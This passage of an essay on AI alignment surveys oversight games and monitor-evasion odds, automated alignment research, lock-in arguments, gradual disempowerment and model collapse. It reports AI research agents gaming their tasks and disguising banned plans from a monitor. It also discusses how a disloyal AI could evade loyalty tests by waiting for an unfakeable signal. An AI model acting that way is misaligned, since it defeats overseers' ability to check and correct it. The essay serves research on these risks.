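- in Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program;
- in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess, and estimated how the ratings rise with general ability. They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps. The chance was 9.4 per cent in Wargames, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, 13.5 per cent in Mafia and 51.7 per cent in Debate, where a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

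Adding steps does not always help. If the Houdini's rating in a game is D points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and neither role has an advantage when the players are equally able. A Guard facing an opponent 400 points more able then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain works only 6 per cent of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, crossing the same gap succeeds 50 per cent of the time in one step, 58 per cent in two and 56 per cent in three. A chain therefore helps only when overseeing is easier than evading, and even then, adding too many steps lowers the chance of success.

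In these games, greater ability did not always favour the evader. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from greater ability than reviewers did, mainly because they wrote working flaws more often, not because they hid them better.

The percentages for whole chains are poor estimates of the risk from an actual AI. They were calculated from games that each covered only one step, the Houdinis were following instructions to be deceptive, and real steps might depend on each other. The calculation also assumes that one lost game ends the chain, whereas in the error model above, later generations can repair earlier mistakes. Which assumption is more accurate depends largely on whether a misaligned generation would let people and other models repair it.

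### What automated researchers have achieved

The first experiments tested whether a strong model can learn well from a weak teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a far weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. They measured the share of the performance gap that GPT-4 recovered. If the weak teacher scores 60 and GPT-4 would score 90 after training on correct answers, a score of 75 after training on the teacher's answers recovers half of the gap.

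On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half, or nearly 80 per cent when its training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much worse for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. Still, a student can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes, which is one way k could be below one. But GPT-4 had no hidden aim that might have led it to misuse its teacher's guidance.

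In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of how a model can learn from a weaker teacher. For five days the copies proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between two small models. The copies of Claude recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

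Their methods did not always work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, while the next best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

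The AI researchers also tried to game the task. On a mathematics test, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the attempts it caught. Anthropic had chosen this problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success, which is rare in alignment research. The experiment is good evidence that AI can search for methods given a reliable score, but Anthropic suggests that designing such scores may become the main bottleneck.

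In a larger study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten faults in small models. These included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

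For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The share of the gap to a perfect score that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for giving in to users to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For deception, it was 82 per cent. On all ten faults, the leading methods also raised scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that the agents had done more than tune their methods to the tests.

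Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the AI agents from a human idea did not help them. However, the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best AI score came from roughly 150 attempts on noisy tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of easily repeated attempts than of who has better ideas.

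One experiment came close to having a model align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The best approach used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

This is encouraging, because a weaker model did most of what a company's own training achieves. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the difference in capability was small. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, so that figure may overstate how well its approach works elsewhere. The study did not measure Sonnet 5's own faults on the same scale, so nobody can calculate k from it.

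A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, though in some it tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the methods in the final results came from these 39 attempts. Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, but the agents were also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

### Faults without a benchmark

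Researchers already knew how to measure the ten faults. Another version of the study, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that most leading models go through.

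A chain of successors can look safer on every benchmark while becoming more dangerous. Suppose the initial error is 10 per cent, of which benchmarks detect nine percentage points and miss one. Each jump in capability multiplies both parts by 1.6, and developers then remove 60 per cent of the detectable part.

| Generation | Error that benchmarks detect | Error that they miss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
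| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 11.5% |

By the fifth generation, the detectable error has fallen by almost 90 per cent, but the total error is higher than at the start. The developers would calculate a k of 0.64 from their benchmarks and conclude that the chain was working.

Real faults might not grow this way. Some repairs also fix faults that nobody was looking for. For example, training on correct health advice reduced misalignment caused by insecure code. But an AI that writes training data for its successor may pass on faults through subliminal learning, even if the data look clean. The outcome depends on how strongly repairs of known faults affect unknown ones, which the August study did not measure.

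Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which faults the next generation will have, using the history of earlier generations. They also worry about faults that appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. An automated researcher can try hundreds of fixes that take half an hour to test, but far fewer that take a week. Alignment could then keep improving and still fall behind capability research, where results often come back faster.

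### Where companies spend AI labour

An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, since much of the daily work is the same. Leike accepted from the start that a system built for alignment might resemble one that speeds up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. He thought companies were likely to automate capability research anyway, so leaving alignment research to people would not slow AI progress much.

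Carlsmith sees some grounds for hope because companies want AI that does difficult work honestly, which gives them a commercial reason to solve part of the evaluation problem. Many alignment experiments also need less computing power than capability experiments. But a failed capability experiment usually wastes only time and money, while a mistaken safety case can do much more harm, so commercial pressure may not make companies check carefully enough. He thinks having too little time or investment is an extremely serious risk even if the research itself goes well.

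Human review could become the scarcest resource. Leike has spoken of automated researchers doing thousands of years of work every week. At 1,000 working years a week, one person reviewing all of it full-time would have a little over two minutes for each year of work. People would have to read a tiny sample or trust other AI systems to do most of the reviewing, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

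In the error model, k rises when a company gives most of its AI labour to capabilities, because the jumps are larger and there is less time for checking. Outsiders need to know how the labour is divided to judge whether a company is following the plan. Anthropic cancelled METR's check of how it divides its computing power, so there is no independent figure even for the company that published these experiments.

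### Testing a whole chain

A direct test would follow several generations of models, each helping to align the next. A separate team would plant hidden faults in the first generation and keep its audits secret from the models doing the alignment research and their human colleagues. Each generation should be clearly more capable than the last and go through long reinforcement learning after its alignment training. In some chains of models, only humans should do the alignment research, to show how much the AI helps.

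The claim would gain strong support if the total error, including the planted faults, shrank in every generation, even when the jumps in capability grew. Researchers would also have to start some chains with worse-aligned models, to find out whether AI help does harm below some level of initial alignment. The audits would need to be large. Starting from an error of 10 per cent, five generations would lower it to 7.7 per cent if k, the ratio of each generation's error to the last, were 0.95, and raise it to 12.8 per cent if k were 1.05. An audit of 100 decisions could easily be too small to distinguish these outcomes.

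Researchers can test the safety assessments separately. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use AI to hide errors in a body of research while another uses AI to try to find them. They also suggest giving AI systems solved research problems whose answers are not in the training data. Over many such cases, a risk stated as 1 per cent should prove to be a real problem about once in 100. If it does so ten times in 100, a company that relies on the assessments will release dangerous models with false confidence.

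It would be evidence against the claim if known faults shrank from one generation to the next while planted ones grew, or if AI help made reviewers more confident but not more accurate. So would a steady rise in k with capability, even from a low starting value, because the chain would then stop converging at some level of capability.

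## The argument that AI could make values or power permanent

If each generation of AI can faithfully align the next, every later generation will serve the same aims as the first. Those aims might be wise, but they might also be one ruler's ambitions or the common opinions of one decade. Emperors and dictators have often wanted to keep their societies as they were, and none has managed it for long. According to the lock-in argument, AI could remove the causes of their failure.

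### What counts as lock-in

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines lock-in roughly as a state that nobody can escape. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman avoid that definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), because whether escape is possible depends on who might try it. For example, AI systems designed to dislike a change might be able to make it but never do so.

They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people could not have predicted its long-run form before then, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. In global value lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than might once have prevailed, and they are very unlikely to adopt any others. Society can still change a great deal in other ways. They acknowledge that the definition fails to distinguish a society that rashly froze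 itself from a thoughtful one that remains open to argument but has already considered most of the arguments.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a broader idea, which covers events that could easily have gone differently and whose effects last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is likely to be. For example, either the United States or China might dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence. Which country won could still matter in the distant future, even if the winner's form of government changed many times.

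### Three things AI would make possible

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They define it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has three parts.

The first claim is that AGI could preserve a detailed specification of values. Written texts record too little to do this. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI could discuss an institution's purpose with its founders at length, then judge new cases long after their deaths. Error correction and copies in many places would protect the AI from damage.

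The second is that AI systems could carry out those values faithfully. This requires solving an easier version of the alignment problem than the one in the previous section. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban competing AI and so have time to check its own with slow, expensive methods. It could restart the original AI to judge difficult cases and frequently reset working systems to a tested state.

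The third is that the institution could prevent disruption from outside if it started with uncontested military and economic power. It could run more loyal AI systems than there are people. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so having an AI watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would reduce this to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving to settle space on their own. Their main doubt is about computer security, because one successful attack could do more damage in a highly centralised world.

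Together, the three parts would weaken most of the forces that have changed governments and values in the past.

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China changed course under new leaders | AI systems that do not age, or much longer human lives |
| Revolt | Soldiers launched coups or failed to stop them | Loyal AI in place of soldiers and police |
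| Conquest | The Spanish and their allies ended the Aztec Empire after about a century | A world government |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A ruler too dominant for inventions to threaten, or an end to major inventions |

It is unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist regimes. But the researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, while Stalin and Mao died in office.

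### How low the risk has to be

If every institution has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, half of them are gone after 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs an annual chance of ending of about 0.00007 per cent, which is 14,000 times lower.

Removing the main causes of failure is not enough to get there, because the hazards from separate causes add up. Suppose a government has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, made up of 0.8 per cent from conquest, 0.6 from coups, 0.4 from succession and 0.2 from everything else. If it eliminates the first three, it has an even chance of lasting about 350 years, which is still nearly 3,000 times too short.

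Over a million years, even very rare events matter. Ord estimates the risk that natural disasters will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000, or one in a million per year. At that rate, an institution that faced no other danger would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to survive such disasters better than people would, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI systems with nuclear power could survive a few dark years.

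They consider the first and third parts of their argument solid and are less sure of the second, because they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could choose to stagnate completely. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

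### Power that secures more power

An institution could reach a point of no return without feedback, but feedback could help it get there. In "lock-in escape velocity", for example, a world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then uses those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on.

Longer and longer periods do not guarantee permanence. If the government has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has a 42 per cent chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to last a million years. Its chance of lasting a trillion years is 15 per cent, and over longer spans the chance falls towards zero. But if it also halves the risk each period, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and then 1.25, its chance of never failing is about 90 per cent. True escape velocity therefore requires the risk per period to fall, as well as the risk per year.

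Other self-reinforcing loops could also help make power permanent. Power is useful for almost any aim, so whoever holds it has a reason to keep it, and rulers who expect to live for centuries have a stronger reason. Rapid technological change could also make rulers invest in surveillance and control just to stay in power for their natural lifetimes. Once those systems were in place, making their rule more stable might take little extra effort.

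The self-improvement loop could create a dominant power in the first place. If AI capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead always has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to a month, the same six-month lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

### MacAskill's mechanisms and his estimate

MacAskill adds several ways to gain lasting influence without an AI-enforced constitution. People who live indefinitely could hold on to power. Those who design new minds, or choose their children's preferences, could pass on their values exactly. A dictator might then need no secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. Well-meaning parents and companies could also halt moral progress by deciding what the next generation believes, if that progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh. People might also modify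 their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become incapable of doubt.

Power could also become permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. The first owners could then keep them indefinitely, and the rules for dividing them up would shape the distribution of power from then on. MacAskill thinks this could matter surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technology, since minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

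He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance is 2,500. It could be expected to fall by a third in different ways. This century might have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely, and otherwise change nothing. Or events this century might be certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other, which would not be lock-in in the ordinary sense.

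MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. The figure is his personal judgement and does not come from a model, so it mainly shows how seriously he takes the possibility.

### Whether anyone would do it

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in is feasible. They accept that very few people might choose to build an institution they could not later change. Building one might also be expensive, and the major powers would find it hard to agree on what to preserve.

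There are also reasons to expect people to try to make values or power permanent. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence, and people with better motives might want to ban the worst weapons forever or protect basic rights. A very rich society could afford the cost. AI could also make agreement easier, because rival countries that don't trust each other to keep a compromise could jointly design systems to enforce it.

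Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds an argument about time. An open society has a new chance to lock itself in every year, while a locked-in society may never open up again. If open societies lock in at a rate a per year and locked-in ones escape at a rate b, the long-run share of time spent locked in is

a/(a + b)

With a at 0.1 per cent a year and b at 1 per cent, this is 9 per cent. If b falls to one in a million, it is 99.9 per cent. So if escape is that rare, even a small yearly chance of lock-in would eventually make lock-in very likely. But the calculation assumes that a stays the same, and an open society could take precautions that reduce it.

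MacAskill has argued that society may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse kind of lock-in, and would like many centuries of reflection before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to protect this period of reflection, or to limit competition between countries, could itself become the permanent ruler.

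### Competition between societies

Hanson had earlier criticised Karnofsky for neglecting competition. A government with total control at home can still lose a war. If competition continues, those who work hardest and spread fastest may come to dominate. In the world Hanson describes, the population grows until its members have to work almost constantly to survive, regardless of what anyone would have preferred.

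Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to end competition than to end ageing or natural disasters, but he gives three ways competition could still end. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take over, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might be too hard to attack. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists similar conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressure: world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. Assadi finds it hard to see what else would stop it.

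Karnofsky also points out that endless competition could have a fairly predictable winner. That outcome would count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, even though nobody chose it. Competition might stop favouring particular values. If AI systems are equally good at war and business whatever their ultimate aims, a group with generous values can compete just as well as a ruthless one. But generous values can still put a group at a disadvantage, for instance if it spends resources on welfare that its rival spends on weapons.

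Competition is therefore a strong objection to the idea that any group could choose the long-run future just by building loyal AI. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that a power that already dominates the world could stay dominant. Hanson doubts that any power will become that dominant, because he is sceptical that one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of all the others.

### Values that drift and instructions that age

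Error correction can preserve a file perfectly, but an AI has to keep learning in order to be useful. If its values and beliefs are spread through the same network, learning new facts may also change its values.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a majority vote among copies of an AI to deal with random changes. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that the same argument misleads every copy, adding copies cannot reduce the error rate below 1 per cent. AI-assisted alignment has the same weakness when AI reviewers share blind spots.

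To catch errors that copies share, the institution could have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot, and look for signs that the more experienced systems have abandoned a rule the less experienced ones would never break. If some idea kept destabilizing its AI systems, it could stop them from studying that idea. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

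It would also have to test its AI systems for loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to work because the testers would be at least as capable as the systems they test, and would notice anything that gives the test away. Today's developers have not managed to hide their tests this well, since recent models often suspect they are being tested. A disloyal AI could also wait for a signal that the testers cannot fake, such as the solution to a math problem that is easy to check but too hard for them to solve.

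An old instruction can be hard to apply even if the AI's values never change. Suppose the founders told it to preserve democracy, and centuries later people can make a thousand copies of themselves. It may be unclear whether each copy should get a vote. The institution could restart the original AI and ask, but someone would first have to explain the new world to it, and the explanation may influence the answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies of the AI in different ways and letting them discuss the case. If they still disagree, the institution can choose an option that is definitely not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best.

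This would keep the institution stable, but after enough doubtful rulings it could be enforcing something its founders would hardly recognise. Errors of interpretation are therefore a bigger problem for the claim that values could last than for the claim that power could. A ruler's AI only has to keep the same group in charge, which is much easier to specify than democracy.

Careful moral reasoning might also lead to the same conclusions from very different starting points. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about ethics could preserve a wide range of values.

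### Institutions that decay

Hanson also denies that immortality brings stability. Firms, clubs and cities can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* describes how it "rots". Each new feature makes the parts of a program depend more on each other, so further changes get harder, and eventually programmers have to start again from scratch. Legal systems get more tangled in a similar way. Hanson suspects that a world government would also decay, because industries with only a few firms innovate less than competitive ones.

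A stored copy of a program does not decay, however. Problems arise when it has to be adapted to a changing world. A dominant institution could slow the changes around it, or rebuild everything except the description of its goals. It might also survive much decay, since an inefficient government often falls only when a rival or rebel exploits its weakness. Without serious rivals, a government could remain in power permanently even if it were slow and wasteful.

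### What history can show

Marten Scheffer, the ecologist who reviewed early-warning signals, found with van Nes and other colleagues that a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries and then levels off (*The vulnerability of aging states*, 2023). They found this pattern in a database of 324 pre-modern states and in a second one with 291 societies, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

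A state's risk of ending levels off as it ages, so a few states have lasted for millennia. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the study, so few people live past 100.

An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found that the age of 42 ancient empires did not affect their risk of ending, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Companies may be similar, since *The mortality of companies* cites evidence that the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms roughly fit a constant risk. Lock-in escape velocity would require the risk to keep falling as an institution gets older, and none of these studies found that.

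The data on how long states last have limits. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts total collapse as the end of a state, but also a new Chinese dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. Many of the dates are approximate. Values can also outlast a state or change completely within one, so how long states last is only loosely related to how long values last.

Having no enemies might prolong a world government less than one would expect. In a simulation of early states described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, growing neighbours annexed about 70 per cent of states, and the rest collapsed from within. All the largest empires collapsed from within, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them. But the simulated crises happen when a farming society's elite outgrows the positions available to it, and AI officials would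 not compete for positions in that way.

According to the University of Exeter, Scheffer thinks modern societies are still vulnerable to the forces that destroyed earlier ones. This is a good reason to doubt that any present-day government will last for many centuries, but it is much weaker evidence about a government run by AI, because no past state could copy its officials or reset them to an earlier condition. Historical records also cover only about 5,000 years, which is too short a period to show a hazard as low as the argument requires, even if some state had achieved it.

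MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. He believes history often follows this pattern, a claim that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. Even if he is right about particular religions or constitutions, they became rigid while people still died and countries still fought, so they cannot show how rigid a society would become if death and war ended.

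### Testing feasibility in advance

Researchers cannot confirm by waiting that an institution will last a million years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk of failure is below 0.00007 per cent, they would have to observe a combined 4.3 million years of operation without a failure across the institutions they studied. But they can test the three parts of the argument separately.

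To test the first part, a group of people could write a charter and explain it at length to an AI. Researchers would then give the group and the AI the same dilemmas, unlike any they had discussed. If the AI predicted the group's decisions well, that would support the claim that AI can preserve complex values. This is easiest to test while the group's members are alive to correct the AI.

To test for drift, researchers could let copies of an AI work and learn for long periods, then compare their judgements with those of the original. The claim would gain support if disagreement soon levelled off, or if supervisors reliably noticed it and removed it with resets. It would lose support if disagreement kept growing and supervisors missed it, or if a single argument could change the values of every copy. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would gain 100,000 years of experience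 in one year, but those years would not be independent, because the copies would share many faults.

To test the third part, teams with few resources could attack a small trial institution run by AI. If they repeatedly broke into it, corrupted its systems or escaped its surveillance, even a dominant power might not be secure.

Under a treaty enforced by AI, each country would have to check that the other's military AI obeyed the treaty. Researchers could test whether such checks would work by planting a secret loyalty in some AI systems and asking inspectors to identify them. If the inspectors failed, rival countries could not rely on such a treaty, and lock-in would probably require a single dominant power or a lasting advantage for defenders.

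## Gradual decline through feedback between people and AI

A society could get stuck even if nobody built an institution meant to last forever. Many small choices, each of which seemed sensible, could narrow its range of opinions or reduce people's influence over business and government. Researchers have described feedback loops between people and AI that might cause either decline. A third loop, in which AI models learn from the output of earlier models, is a useful comparison because researchers have already tested predictions that the models will collapse.

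### Beliefs that return as evidence

People ask chatbots for advice, and developers train new chatbots partly on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may then hear a model repeat their own opinions and mistake the repetition for independent support.

In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people, N in total, try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each of them takes an imperfect measurement in every round. The AI combines everyone's conclusions, giving each person's a weight of λ₁, and announces the result. Each person then adds the AI's answer to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. The mistake is that people treat this answer as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. The gain of the loop is

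(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the gain is one or less, new measurements correct old errors and everyone converges on the truth. If the gain is above one, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give a gain of 0.81, and weights of 0.11 give a gain of 1.21.

"Wrong" here only means not exactly right. At a gain of 1.1, each round of measurements counts about 5 per cent less than the one before, so the final answer still draws on roughly 40 rounds of evidence and may be close to the truth. At a gain of 4, it draws on just over three rounds. A large number of users does not guarantee a high gain, because people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues also leave out fact-checking and anything AI learns independently of people, and say it is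 an open question how these would interact with the loop.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, playing people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy summarised the group's views and presented itself as an expert. After 200 rounds on each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group had converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the copies were told to consult the expert and never received new evidence about the topic.

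Language models are also poor substitutes for people in such experiments. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who read online comments. The simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by less each time, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

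Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of ideas related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They expected variety to start falling faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could test, though other measures gave unclear results for one update. Among the heaviest users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

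Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. An update may change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. The loop also requires that users' earlier opinions shaped the new version, and the data do not show this.

Even a real feedback loop can level off. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 writers who share a language model. Their styles grow more alike at first, and then the remaining variety holds steady. Variety falls faster and further if the model is retrained on their writing, while adapting the model to each writer preserves up to three times as much variety. People may also supply variety that AI lacks. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while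 mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people choose what to buy and how to vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need for human work is easy to underrate because every society so far has had it. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to keep the roles they still hold. This can happen even if no AI seeks power or disobeys an instruction.

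In the American economy, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If companies that rely on AI outcompete those that rely on people, workers lose wages and therefore much of their influence as customers, and their strikes become less effective. The feedback can start before AI can do a job, because people who expect the job to be automated invest less in learning it, which makes automating it more attractive.

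Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

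Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI profits and used AI for policing could be similarly independent of its citizens, and could also predict and stop their protests.

These systems could also weaken each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more AI. A remedy may only move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes.

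Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the gain of any of these loops, and the outcome depends on it. Suppose cheaper AI directly lowers labour's share of income from 60 to 50 per cent. If each point lost weakens workers' political influence enough to lower the share by a further 0.4 points, the total loss is about 17 points and the share settles near 43 per cent. If each point lost lowers the share by a further 1.1 points, it keeps falling until something else stops it. Labour's share could also fall almost to zero without feedback, because AI keeps getting cheaper. That decline would be serious but not self-reinforcing, and people might still have the political power to respond.

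### Power without labour

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can stop earning wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems own nothing, the income they produce goes to their human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Wealthy people would still decide which culture to pay for, and leaders would still hold their offices, with honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining nearly all the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

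Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long enough to cause a gradual decline. He expects AI-assisted alignment to remove the remaining faults soon unless the AI sabotages it, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. He accepts that slight misalignment might persist, for instance because customers prefer AI that flatters them.

Ownership has not always protected people who stopped being useful. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting far ahead. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. In an online discussion of Davidson's reply, a defender of the argument pointed out that the British tax office still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say over it. A critic answered that English kings lost their power through civil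 war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

Norway is a more hopeful case. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes an essay whose best case for a world without human labour is a richer and more unequal Norway, where wealth from AI benefits everyone as oil wealth does now. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. If that is why it stayed one, the threshold for institutions is a basin boundary, and countries that enter the transition with strong laws and broad ownership might keep them while institutions in other countries decline.

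Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes things worse. People who feel threatened organise, and their opposition can slow a technology, redirect it or cause a sudden political break. This objection is strong against any forecast of smooth decline, but weaker against the claim that decline could become irreversible. Strikes and protests work best while institutions still need the people who take part, so opposition would have to succeed before AI made those people unnecessary.

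### Model collapse and the premise that changed

In the third loop, AI output enters the data on which developers train the next model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on text from Wikipedia, used it to write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse, losing rare content first. Chance alone can cause that loss. If a fact appears once in every 1,000 examples and each dataset has 1,000 examples, the fact has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next dataset. Later models then cannot relearn it from the data.

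In the mathematical version, each new dataset replaced the last, and the error grew without limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the original data and added each new batch to it. The table compares the results for a simple statistical model, with the squared error from one round of training set to 1.

| Rounds of training | New data replace old | New data replace old, in ever larger batches | All data kept |
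|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
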